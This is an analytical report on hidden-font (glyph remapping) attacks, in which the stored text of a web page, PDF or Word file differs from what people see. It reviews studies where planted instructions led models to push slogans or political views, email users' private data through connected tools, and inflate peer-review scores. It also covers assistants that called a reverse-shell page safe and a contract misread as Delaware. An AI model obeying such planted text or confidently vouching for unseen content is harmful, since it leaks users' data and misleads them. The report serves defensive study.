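A warden can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm accuses an innocent sender, and a miss lets a hidden message through. Write α for the probability of a false alarm on an ordinary message and β for the probability of missing a hidden one. Turning a message into a yes-or-no verdict cannot increase the divergence, so the two error rates must satisfy

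α log₂[α/(1−β)] + (1−α) log₂[(1−α)/β] ≤ D(P_C‖P_S).

If the warden must never accuse an innocent sender, α is 0 and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^(−D). With a divergence of 0.21 bits, the warden misses at least 87% of the hidden messages. At 1 bit the minimum is 50%, and at 10 bits it is about 0.1%.

Cachin warns that such results are only as good as the model of ordinary messages. If ordinary messages were random bits, the prisoners could achieve perfect security by encrypting theirs with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, but no real warden would let prisoners send each other random bits.

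### One view or two

Cachin's warden sees the whole message, but a person looking at a web page sees only the rendered view, and a text filter sees only the text view. The following argument uses Cachin's method to work out how much the second view adds, though the argument is not in Cachin's paper.

Suppose that the text and rendered views of an honest page differ with probability e, and that those of a remapped page always differ. Suppose also that each view looks ordinary on its own, meaning that it has the same distribution for remapped pages as for honest ones.

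Imagine a tiny web on which every page contains one word, either "cat" or "dog", and e is 0.001:

| Text view | Rendered view | Share of honest pages | Share of remapped pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 49.95% | 0% |
| dog | dog | 49.95% | 0% |
| cat | dog | 0.05% | 50% |
| dog | cat | 0.05% | 50% |

A warden who reads only the text finds "cat" on half of the honest pages and half of the remapped ones, so any rule based on that text will flag the same share of both. If it catches 30% of the remapped pages, it also flags 30% of the honest ones, which is no better than picking pages at random. The same is true for a warden who sees only the rendered view. The divergence is zero for each warden, so the page has what Cachin calls perfect security, even though it uses no secret key.

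A warden who reads both views can flag every page where they differ. This catches all the remapped pages and wrongly flags a fraction e (one in a thousand) of the honest ones.

The divergence of remapped from honest pages shows how much evidence the second view provides. Only the last two rows of the table contribute to it:

D(P_S‖P_C) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.0005) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.0005) = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

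Real pages contain more than one word, but a lower bound still holds. Reduce each page to a single fact, whether its two views differ. The answer is "yes" with probability 1 for a remapped page and e for an honest one. Since this reduction cannot increase the divergence,

D(P_S‖P_C) ≥ 1 × log₂(1/e) = log₂(1/e).

This formula reverses Cachin's order, D(P_C‖P_S). In the original order, the divergence is infinite whenever some honest pages have matching views, because remapped pages never do. It would be infinite even if 99% of honest pages had mismatched views, although the warden would then learn almost nothing from a mismatch. The reversed divergence does depend on e. If a warden knows only that a page's views differ, the odds that the page is remapped rise by a factor of 1/e, or 1,000 in the example.

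Even when e is low, most flagged pages can be honest. If one page in 100,000 is remapped, a million pages contain 10 remapped ones and about 1,000 honest ones with differing views. The warden would flag all of these, but only about 1% of them would be remapped.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that each view looks ordinary fits a contract that shows "Maryland" and stores "Delaware", since both are plausible, but it fits hidden instructions less well. If the text view of a soup recipe tells an AI system to recommend a certain brand, a filter that reads only the text could flag it. Tests that examine only one view can therefore beat chance on many machine-only instructions, though they have less evidence when one ordinary fact replaces another.

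The views of honest pages can also differ for many reasons. Google's spam policies for web search accept several kinds of hidden content, including tabs that open on a click, slideshows, pop-up explanations and text meant only for screen readers. Liu and Ming describe a two-column page in a PDF that a person reads across in rows, as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the left column first, so some software extracts A, C, E, B, D, F. No letter is missing or wrong, but a strict comparison would report a difference. The value of e therefore depends on which differences the warden decides to ignore.

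Reading the rendered view is itself unreliable. OCR can misread a letter on an honest page or overlook a small change on a remapped one. Suppose a comparison misses 10% of remapped pages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The guaranteed divergence is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits,

down from about 10 in the ideal example. These error rates are only illustrative, and the real ones depend on the pages and the software.

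### Is it a kind of cloaking?

Search engines have long dealt with *cloaking*, which Google defines as presenting different content to users and search engines in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users. One of Google's examples is a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and people a page about discount drugs.

A cloaking site changes what it sends depending on who is visiting. According to *A Whole New World* (2025), which applies the idea to AI agents that browse the web, a server can check a visitor's network address or how the visitor's software identifies itself. It can also exploit the fact that some automated visitors do not run a page's scripts. *The Chameleon Attack* (2020) lists further types, including pages that change with the time of the visit.

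Cloaking and remapping can both lead a person and a model to read different texts at the same address. A cloaking site usually sends two files, while a remapped page is one file whose underlying text differs from what appears on screen. *The Chameleon Attack* describes detectors that download a page several times under different identities and compare the results. This method misses remapping if every visitor receives the same page, because all the downloads match. Comparing the text and rendered views of a single download can catch remapping but miss cloaking, because each version of a cloaked page may be consistent. A defender worried about both has to make both comparisons.

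An investigator can also prove the mismatch on a remapped page from one saved copy with its fonts, but generally needs both the version that the person received and the version that the software received to prove cloaking.

Google lists hidden text, such as white text on a white background, separately from cloaking. A machine-only message in a remapped font is closer to hidden text, because it is also in the file that everyone receives. Google's hidden-text rule covers only content placed on a page solely to manipulate search engines. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. The policies do not cover a contract emailed to a lawyer who then gives it to a language model.

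### Two readers of one file

Security researchers use another term, *parser differential*, for an input that two programs read differently. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. *Certified Splitting* (2026) mentions the example of request smuggling, where two web servers disagree about where one request ends and the next begins, so one may let through a request it never checked. *CBCL* (2026) cites earlier work on parser differential attacks against X.509 certificates, which browsers use to check a website's identity.

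A remapped page is best described as a single file from which the browser and the text extractor produce different texts. Nobody has to share a secret or cooperate with the author, and the author does not need to know who is visiting. This description covers machine-only and human-only messages without changing anyone's role.

The description does not explain why a model might obey what it reads. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) discusses a broader class of problems in which two sides give the same data different meanings. In command injection, for example, an application treats input as plain text, but another program treats it as a command. A hidden instruction to a language model involves two such gaps. The font creates the first, because the person and the model read different words. The second arises if the model treats the words it reads as a command when its user meant them only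 as material to read. The Maryland contract involves only the first gap, so training a model to ignore planted instructions would not correct the name of the state.

Unlike many parser differentials, remapped pages don't require a bug in either program, so fixing one of the programs will not solve the problem. Either another part of the reading pipeline has to compare their results, or the model has to receive the same view of the page as the person.

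The comparison is also harder to automate than one between two programs. *Certified Splitting* proves that, for certain simple rules for dividing text into tokens, a computer can always determine whether two sets of rules would ever disagree and, if they would, produce an input on which they do. Those rules are precise enough to analyse in advance, but there is no equally precise rule for when a shape looks like a "d" to a person, so a defender has to examine the shapes in each new font or the appearance of each new page.

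## Do language models follow instructions that a font hides from people?

Language models sometimes follow instructions that a remapped font hides from people. In two studies, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the wording and what the instruction asked for. These rates show how often models follow instructions planted in a document, but not whether the font affects this, because neither study tested the same instructions in an ordinary font. Some newer models resist planted instructions well, but attackers who can keep revising their text still often succeed.

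### Planted messages in web pages and PDFs

Xiong and colleagues released their study in May 2025 and published it that November in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. In their first experiment, they used remapped fonts to hide instructions in web pages and PDFs, gave the documents to language models and checked whether the planted message reached the user. Some instructions promoted a company's slogan and others a political opinion. One PDF looked like a news article about baseball. The model summarised it normally at first, but when the user asked for a more detailed analysis, it gave biased political commentary.

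| Format | Company slogan | Political opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 46.67% | 20% |
| PDF | 70% | 63.33% |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a web page's markup interferes with the hidden text, but did not test this. The percentages fit groups of 30 trials, since 46.67% is 14 out of 30. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the slogan gap about one time in ten. The gap for political opinions is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

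The results on placement and repetition are weaker. Slogan instructions succeeded 40% of the time at the top of a document, 30% in the middle and 20% at the bottom. For political instructions, the rates were 30%, 30% and 10%. A single copy of an instruction worked 10% of the time, and repeating it raised the rate to as much as 50%. The placement rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per position, so the difference between 40% and 20% may be only two successes. Slogans and political instructions had the same success rate in the middle, although Xiong and colleagues describe a 10-point advantage for slogans at every position.

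Xiong and colleagues tested six models: Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, at 76.67% for slogans and 80% for political opinions. Claude 3 Haiku reached 50% and Claude 3 Sonnet 39.47%. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, perhaps because they understand language better. But the older models in this comparison came from Anthropic and the newer one from OpenAI, so the difference may be due to the company rather than the model's age.

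Newer models have superseded all six. OpenAI had reached GPT-6 by September 2026, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic released its latest models that November and described them in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Requests to email private data

The second experiment tested whether hidden text could make a model leak a user's data. Xiong and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model that Anthropic has since replaced, to a Gmail account. They used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models operate external tools. In each test, the user had already given the model permission to send email and had mentioned some personal information in the chat. The user then uploaded a document with a hidden instruction to email that information to the attacker. All the data were synthetic.

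The researchers varied the sensitivity of the data, the wording of the request and whether the user had earlier asked the model to send an ordinary email. The wording was either direct, openly asking for the data, or disguised, presenting the email as a routine task. They ran 60 tests for each condition, each with a different user's chat history.

| Data | Direct request | Direct request after an ordinary email | Disguised request |
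|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 50% | 75% | 91.67% |
| Age | 66.67% | 96.67% | 100% |
| Phone number | 43.33% | 70% | 90% |
| Location | 30% | 63.33% | 86.67% |
| Social Security number | 0% | Generally refused | 20% |
| Credit card number | 0% | Generally refused | 30% |

After an ordinary email request, the model sometimes refused only in part, writing to the attacker but leaving out the sensitive number. This protected the data, but the model still followed an instruction that its user had never given.

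### Did the wording matter?

Xiong and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of success when the others stay the same. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Raising e to the power of a factor's coefficient gives the number by which that factor multiplies the odds.

| Change | Coefficient | p-value | Odds multiplied by |
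|---|---|---|---|
| One level more sensitive | −1.331 | 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| Earlier email request | 0.516 | 0.180 | 1.68 |
| Disguised wording | 0.120 | 0.755 | 1.13 |

Only sensitivity is statistically significant in the regression. Each step up in sensitivity, from low to medium or from medium to high, cuts the odds of a leak by about three quarters. The regression gives no good evidence that wording mattered, although the study says that wording "plays a decisive role".

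The regression also conflicts with the study's own percentages. For names, the better of the two direct conditions succeeded in 45 of 60 tests, while disguised requests succeeded in 55 of 60. The odds of success rise from 45/15 = 3 to 55/5 = 11, a factor of about 3.7. The regression estimates a factor of 1.13, and its 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 2.4.

The regression may have been based on far fewer tests than the percentages. Six kinds of data, two wordings and two chat histories make 24 combinations, or 1,440 tests at 60 each. With that many tests, the standard error for wording, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, should be roughly 0.12, but the reported value is 0.385, which would fit one or two hundred tests. The effect of sensitivity is the safer finding because it appears in both analyses. The effect of wording looks large in the percentages, but the regression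 does not confirm it.

### What does the font add?

To measure the font's effect, an experimenter would need three versions of each document: one without the instruction, one with it in an ordinary font, and one with it in a remapped font. The font's effect would be the difference in results between the last two. Xiong and colleagues did not report results for the same instruction in an ordinary font.

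If the reading pipeline extracts only the characters, the model receives the same input whether an instruction is in a remapped font or an ordinary one, so the font cannot make the model more likely to follow it. A 70% success rate with a remapped PDF would then reflect how often the model follows that instruction in any font, and white text on a white background might have worked as well. The font could make a difference if the model also received an image of the page.

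*CrackedPDFs* (2026), which presents a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, likewise treats remapped fonts and hidden HTML comments as examples of the same problem. The font should therefore mainly affect what people see. Someone who opens the baseball article before uploading it sees nothing odd. But the study did not measure how often people notice such a font, and Xiong and colleagues leave a fuller assessment of its stealth to future work.

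Xiong and colleagues checked whether 60 antivirus products, including ones from Microsoft, Kaspersky and McAfee, would flag the remapped fonts, and none did. They explain that antivirus software mostly looks for executable code and the signatures of known malware, while a remapped font only draws the wrong letters. The result shows that these products don't check for remapping, but it gives little evidence of how hard such a check would be. They suggest that OCR and analysis of the font's mapping table could find the mismatch.

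### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Three of the same researchers took part in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a larger study from May 2026 with a better control. It tested 12 models from five companies on 898 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once in its original form and once with a hidden instruction at the top asking for a positive review.

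The analysis covers papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the level the study treats as acceptance. This table gives the share of those papers that rose to 8 or higher for six of the models:

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
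| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |

Newer models were not generally more vulnerable in these results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction far better than the older GPT-4o-mini. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out in May 2026, almost a year after Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the instruction worked about equally well on both. The results also varied with the papers used. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 91.9% for ICLR 2023 to 25.8% for ICLR 2025, with the same instruction and scoring scale.

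Comparing each paper with its clean version shows that the instruction caused the large increases. Small changes are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 raised the scores of 7.3% to 13% of its low-scored papers, but a model can score the same paper slightly differently on a second review, and papers selected for a low first score are likely to score higher the second time. Reviewing the clean papers twice would have shown how much of the change was chance.

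With the hidden instruction, GPT-5.4-mini made fewer negative comments on about a third of its low-scored papers, although none of those papers' scores reached 8. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* interprets such drops as softer criticism, but here too, some of them may be ordinary variation between reviews.

The researchers then varied the instruction for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, using papers from ICLR 2023:

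- *Wording* made the largest difference. The least effective of five wordings raised the scores of 36.7% of the low-scored papers, and the most effective raised all of them.
- *Position* also mattered. The instruction raised 91.1% of scores from the bottom of the paper, 73.4% from the top and 58.2% from the middle.
- *Repetition* did not help. One copy raised 58.2% of scores, while three to nine copies raised between 46.8% and 51.9%.

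In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, instructions were least effective at the bottom, and repeating them increased success. The later result on position rests on more data, since its percentages are consistent with a group of 79 papers. But the two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so neither gives a general rule. A defender who checks only the start of a document, or looks only for repeated instructions, could miss many attacks.

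### How well do current models resist?

The newest models in the two font studies date from spring 2026. Tests of later models mostly report success rates for indirect prompt injection in general, without a separate figure for remapped fonts. These rates still help judge the risk for models that read only extracted text.

Anthropic's own reports show very low rates of successful prompt injection against its recent models. In July 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar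 to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

Other companies have published less, which makes comparison difficult. In a survey of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. OpenAI reported them only for connections to outside services, and Google reported none for Gemini 3. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A remapped web page or PDF would count as outside content.

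Even a single test can be harder on some models than on others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Shade, an attacking agent that Gray Swan trained to write injections. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of coding and personal assistants at work and chose points where an outsider could have placed text. Shade writes an injection for one of these points, and the model under test continues from there. The attack succeeds if the model does what the attacker wanted. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work less well against other models, and the report advises caution in comparing models' results.

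The attacker's persistence also changes the results. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), hand-written injections failed in all 16 valid tests on each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With only 16 tests per model, an attack that works 17% of the time would still fail every test in about one series out of 20. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many model families, found an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules were used.

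*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares fixed attacks with ones that adapt to the model. Its researchers tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. They first tried each injection as written, then revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. Four of the agents show the difference:

| Model | Original injection | After revision | Revised: change the answer | Revised: change something in an application |
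|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was also tested in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, where the font-hidden instruction rarely raised a paper's score to the acceptance level. Its result here suggests that resisting one fixed sentence is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can try again. The author of a web page usually can't see how a visitor's model responds, but can test attacks beforehand on any model the public can use. Some of that testing may also help against other models, since 284 of the 1,024 tasks had a successful attack against all seven agents.

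The agents were better at refusing unwanted actions than at keeping planted text out of their answers. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, gave the attacker's answer in about 41% of the tasks where that was the attacker's goal. In the other tasks, where the attacker wanted a change made in an application, it made the change only about 8% of the time.

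## Can a font hide from a model what a person sees?

A font can show a person words that are hidden from software reading the same page. Researchers demonstrated this in 2017 by misleading plagiarism checkers, search engines and a system that assigns papers to reviewers. More recent demonstrations have misled AI assistants about a dangerous web page and a contract. In these cases the software receives incomplete or false information but no command, so a model that refuses every planted instruction can still give the wrong answer.

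### Peer review and plagiarism

In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood, Shen and colleagues at the University of South Florida described attacks on three kinds of online service that accept PDFs. All three kinds of service extracted the stored text and ignored the fonts, because running OCR on every page takes much more computing. Users also tend to trust PDFs, since common programs can't easily edit them.

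One target was the software that matches conference submissions with reviewers. INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, used latent semantic indexing, which estimates how similar documents are from the words they contain. An author colluding with a reviewer could try to steer a paper to that reviewer by storing words typical of the reviewer's own papers in the file. The software would find a close match, while a remapped font would show human readers the words the author wrote.

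A simplified example shows how much a single word can matter. Suppose the software counts only three words:

| Word | Submitted paper, as seen | Submitted paper, as stored | Reviewer's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| router | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| sensor | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| cipher | 0 | 8 | 9 |

A common measure of similarity, the cosine, multiplies the two counts for each word, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists of counts. For the paper as people see it, the similarity is

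(8×0 + 6×2 + 0×9) / (√(8² + 6²) × √(2² + 9²)) ≈ 0.13.

It rises to 0.91 for the stored text, which has "cipher" wherever a person sees "router". One remapped font is enough for this pair because no letter occurs twice in "cipher". Markwood and colleagues also dealt with harder pairs, in which a stored letter needed several shapes or the two words had different lengths.

Markwood and colleagues tested the attack on their own reconstruction of INFOCOM's assignment system. They trained it on 2,094 recent papers by 114 members of a security conference's programme committee, which reviews the conference's papers, and used another 100 papers as test submissions. By masking enough words, they could match a paper to one chosen reviewer or to three at once. The experiment shows that the matching method was vulnerable, but it did not test whether the organisers of a live conference would notice the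 attack.

*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI* (2024) reports that many conferences have since adopted SPECTER, a model that turns a document's text into a list of numbers representing its content. The paper still treats collusion between authors and reviewers as a major threat. A remapped font could mislead SPECTER if the conference extracted the text from the PDF, but not if authors typed their abstracts into a web form.

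Plagiarism checkers have a similar weakness. A student can hand in a copied essay whose file stores gibberish behind the visible words, so the checker finds nothing to match. A similarity score of zero would look odd, though, because original essays share common phrases with other work. Markwood and colleagues scrambled only part of the text in ten published papers, so that the papers scored between 5% and 15% on Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker. A teacher who saw only that score would have little reason to look further, but would see the gibberish immediately after copying a scrambled paragraph into a text editor.

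### Four search engines

For the third attack, Markwood and colleagues masked five well-known papers as gibberish and submitted them to four search engines. An attacker could use the same method to make a search for an ordinary topic return a PDF that displays advertising or illegal material. On each engine, all five papers had the same result:

| Search engine | Indexed the papers? | Did the attack succeed? | What happened afterwards |
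|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No | Google treated the papers as spam and removed them |
| Bing | Yes | Yes | The papers stayed in the index |
| Yahoo! | Yes | Yes | The spam filter caught the papers at first but later let them through |
| DuckDuckGo | Yes | Yes | The papers stayed in the index |

Google's result shows that a search engine could already catch some of these files in 2017, at least when one of the two texts was gibberish. That protection may not have lasted, because *Content Subversion Against 1 Information-Based Systems* (Xiong, 2025), a later journal paper with a nearly identical abstract, lists Google among the engines that the attack deceived. It also extends the idea to QR codes and barcodes.

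### Why a whole document took about 84 fonts

Masking an entire document raises the noon/door problem on every page, since a stored e may have to appear as a t in one word, a k in the next and a comma after that. The document needs at least as many fonts as the number of different shapes any one stored character has to take. Replacing a few words may take only two or three fonts, but in a long masked document, a common stored letter eventually has to take nearly every shape on the visible page.

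Markwood and colleagues made one font for each visible glyph. In the font for d, for example, any stored character appears as a d. This took about 84 fonts. Capital and small letters account for 52 and digits for 10, which leaves about 22 for punctuation and other symbols. The same set could mask any document automatically, so they didn't have to work out new fonts for each one.

This convenience makes the attack easier to detect. A font that draws every letter as a d has no ordinary use, and a file with dozens of such fonts would stand out to anyone who inspected it. Markwood and colleagues proposed a check that examines the fonts themselves. A contract with one altered word contains far less evidence of tampering.

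### A dangerous page that assistants called safe

By 2018, criminals were using a custom font to disguise the source text of a fake bank login page, as Proofpoint's *Phishing template uses fake fonts to decode content and evade detection* describes. LayerX, a browser security vendor, tested a similar disguise against AI assistants in December 2025 and published the results in March 2026.

LayerX built a page that seemed to offer an "easter egg", a hidden extra, for fans of the video game BioShock. Readers saw instructions to type a command into their computer. The command would open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the machine.

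The page's text view was mostly harmless fan fiction about video games. This was a machine-only message, because the page's style rules shrank it and coloured it to match the background. The dangerous instructions, which only humans could read, appeared in the text view as a shorter stretch of what looked like random letters and digits. The custom font displayed these characters as readable text.

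LayerX then posed as a wary visitor and asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All eleven said it was, and in many cases the assistant encouraged the user to follow the instructions. LayerX also asked questions designed to help the assistants find the trick, but none of them found it.

LayerX concludes that the font can compromise "every AI system in the market", a broader claim than its test supports. LayerX chose assistants that read a page's HTML without rendering it, so none of them had access to the visible instructions. Their eleven failures are therefore closer to one repeated finding than to eleven independent ones. The test does not show how an assistant that looks at the rendered page would do.

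The assistants could still have avoided their mistake. They could not read the instructions, but they did receive a block of unexplained characters, and they could have told the user that they had not seen the page as a person sees it. LayerX recommends this kind of caution for any assistant that can't render a page and compare the two texts. The answer would be less useful, but it would not falsely reassure the user.

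### The vendors' replies

LayerX reported the problem to seven vendors in mid-December 2025. Most closed the report within three days:

| Vendor | Reported | Outcome | Reason or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16 December | Accepted 17 December | Opened a security case and, according to LayerX, fully addressed the problem |
| Google | 16 December | Accepted 17 December as high priority, closed 27 January 2026 | Found no scenario with significant harm to users and called the attack too reliant on social engineering |
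| Anthropic | 16 December | Closed 16 December | Its programme excludes social engineering and problems with the content of model responses |
| OpenAI | 16 December | Closed 17 December | The report lacked the required impact, and such issues were out of scope |
| xAI | 16 December | Closed 17 December | Its programme excludes problems with models |
| Perplexity | 14 December | Closed 17 December | A known limitation of language models, not a flaw in its security controls |
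| Dia | 14 December | Closed 16 December | Its programme excludes prompt injections that only cause misinformation or unexpected behaviour |

*Social engineering* means deceiving a person into doing something harmful, rather than breaking into a computer directly. LayerX speculates that Google closed the case because a fix would take too much effort, but Google gave a different reason.

The vendors had grounds to exclude the report from programmes for security flaws. A person has to open a terminal and type the command, and the page does not run code by itself, break into a vendor's servers or take anything from a user's account. But the product still has a fault, because the assistant confidently gave a wrong answer when the user asked whether a page was safe.

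Perplexity compared the attack to a person reading bad advice on any website and choosing to follow it, but this comparison leaves out the assistant's role. In LayerX's scenario, the visitor already distrusts the page and wants a second opinion. LayerX argues that an assistant that calls the page safe lends its authority to the attacker. This argument is convincing even if the attack is social engineering, as the vendors label it, because social engineering depends on trust and the assistant provides some.

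The extent of any harm is unknown. LayerX did not test whether people would type the command, or whether an assistant's answer would change their decision. Malwarebytes, another security company, argues in *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) that the risk is real. It concedes that the attack relies heavily on social engineering, but cites ClickFix scams, in which criminals persuade people to infect their own devices, as evidence that such tactics work.

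Malwarebytes advises people to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of relying on its reading of the page. On LayerX's page, this would expose the trick because the pasted text would be the meaningless string, not the command shown on screen. If the user instead typed out the command they saw, the assistant could judge it.

### Three versions of a contract

A lawyer who asks a model about a contract may have no suspicion to begin with. In May 2026, Tritium and a group of legal technologists called LegalQuants tested this situation with a set of fonts they named Noroboto. They prepared a confidentiality agreement in three versions, each as a Word document and as a PDF. All three looked normal to a person, but the stored text differed:

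| Version | What the software received | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Full obfuscation | Meaningless codes throughout | The strongest agents noticed and found another way to read the document, while free services often failed |
| Partial obfuscation | A readable contract with meaningless codes in place of "successors and assigns" | Some services, particularly inexpensive ones, gave a wrong answer about the Word version |
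| Replacement | A readable contract with "Delaware" where people saw "Maryland" | Every service gave the wrong state for the Word version, and most did for the PDF |

The fully disguised contract was the least effective against strong models. One model deciphered an early version from the stored codes alone. After Tritium made the codes harder to decipher, the leading models rendered the document as an image and read that with OCR. Some free services invented the contract's contents, including one that named "Google, Inc." as a party.

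Tritium points out that OCR returns characters in boxes, without the structure that a Word file records. An agent that recovers the words this way has to work out where clauses begin and end, and a tool that suggests edits inside Word may no longer work. A party that disguises its whole contract could therefore slow down the other side's software even if the software recovers every word.

For the partial version, the testers asked whether anything in the document extended the confidentiality duties to successors or assigns, as the visible clause did. Tritium writes that partial obfuscation fools even the best models, but it describes wrong answers from only some services. The evidence for the replacement version is stronger, because all the services failed on the same Word document.

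These were informal tests by Tritium, a company that sells legal software. It did not publish the number of services or trials, so nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate. It also did not explain why PDFs misled fewer services than Word files did. Some services may convert PDF pages to images but read Word files only as text.

### Why the least conspicuous change worked best

An agent that can both extract text and render pages has to decide when rendering is worth the extra work. Tritium suspects that agents accept the stored text when it looks valid, because rendering and OCR take more work, and that they do so more often with long documents. Meaningless codes on every page show that extraction has failed. A few codes in an otherwise readable contract are a weaker sign, and the word "Delaware" isn't a sign of failure, since many real contracts choose Delaware law.

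A small calculation shows why trusting plausible text can seem reasonable. Suppose it costs 10 cents to render a contract and read it with OCR, and a wrong answer about a clause costs the user $1,000. If rendering always catches the error, it is worth the money when the chance of a mismatch is above

$0.10 / $1,000 = 1 in 10,000.

An agent reading a fully disguised contract should render the page because it has evidence that the text is almost certainly wrong. For the replaced contract, it can rely only on how often contracts in general have a mismatch, which may be far below 1 in 10,000. If it skips rendering because that rate is so low, it saves 10 cents on nearly every document but misreads the altered contract.

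The figures are invented, but they show that the sensible policy depends on how much a wrong answer could cost. At $1 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 million, and rendering every contract is easier to justify. In Tritium's example, a person reads a price as $2,000,000 and a model reads it as $1,000,000. An agent that waits for visible signs of trouble would treat this contract like any other, even though misreading the price could cost far more than the check.

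Tritium and Markwood and colleagues both propose checking fonts for letters with the wrong shapes, which the Maryland contract has and an honest contract normally does not. These checks do not depend on whether the stored text looks suspicious.

### A misinformed model

LayerX describes its page as a form of prompt injection, and Dia applied its prompt-injection rules to the page in its reply. But neither the fan fiction nor the random-looking characters told the assistant to do anything. The only instructions were for the human visitor, and the assistant could not read them. The Maryland contract does not contain a command either.

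Many defences against prompt injection try to control whose instructions a model follows. Xiong and colleagues mention StruQ, which separates trusted prompts from user data, and FATH, which uses tags based on hashes (short codes computed from data). Even if such a defence worked perfectly, the model would still answer "Delaware", because it would take its facts from the stored text.

For the same reason, the low injection rates reported for some recent models are little evidence of how well those models resist these attacks. Refusing to follow a document's instructions is different from doubting its facts, and a lawyer could not use a model that doubted every fact in a contract.

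Filters that remove hidden text could help with LayerX's page but not with the replaced contract, where they would find nothing to remove. On LayerX's page, a filter could recognise the fan fiction by its tiny size and by its colour, which matches the background. Removing it would not reveal the dangerous instructions, but the assistant would be left with only a meaningless string and little reason to call the page safe.

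The error can also spread through a company without anyone asking a question about the document. Van der Slikke-Kirillov's *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice*, published a week after the first Noroboto article, describes a PDF that shows a settlement of $1,400,000 but yields $400 when software extracts the text. Some companies use language models to sort incoming documents and decide who must approve a payment. If such a system sends small settlements to junior staff, it could send them this PDF with a summary that lists the amount as $400. The junior employee would see the real amount only by opening the PDF.

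## Does it matter whether the model reads the page's text or looks at its image?

Yes, and it can matter more than which model reads the page. Giving the model an image of the page defeats glyph remapping, as long as the software always supplies the image and leaves out the extracted text. But models misread some text in images, and attackers can put instructions or altered images where a model will see them.

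### From raw HTML to screenshots

The most complete input is the page's *raw HTML*, the code from which the browser builds the page. It includes comments and metadata that the browser never displays. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists both among the places that can hold planted instructions. Raw HTML is also bulky. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) describes a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines.

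Many pipelines give the model only the text extracted from the page. The extractor discards comments and most other markup. Some extractors also discard text that the page's style rules hide, but remapped letters pass through either way.

The *accessibility tree* is the browser's summary of a page for screen readers. It lists each heading, button and text box with its role and label, and reduces Vardanyan's form field to two entries. The labels use stored characters, so a word stored as "cat" but displayed as "dog" appears in the tree as "cat". Browsers omit elements that the page does not display at all, but generally keep white text on a white background.

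A *screenshot* contains only pixels. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper about detecting attacks on screenshot-based agents, describes agents that receive no HTML or DOM. Such an agent sees "dog" and uses the picture to choose where to click. A *mixture* combines a screenshot with some of the page's text, often a numbered list of buttons and links.

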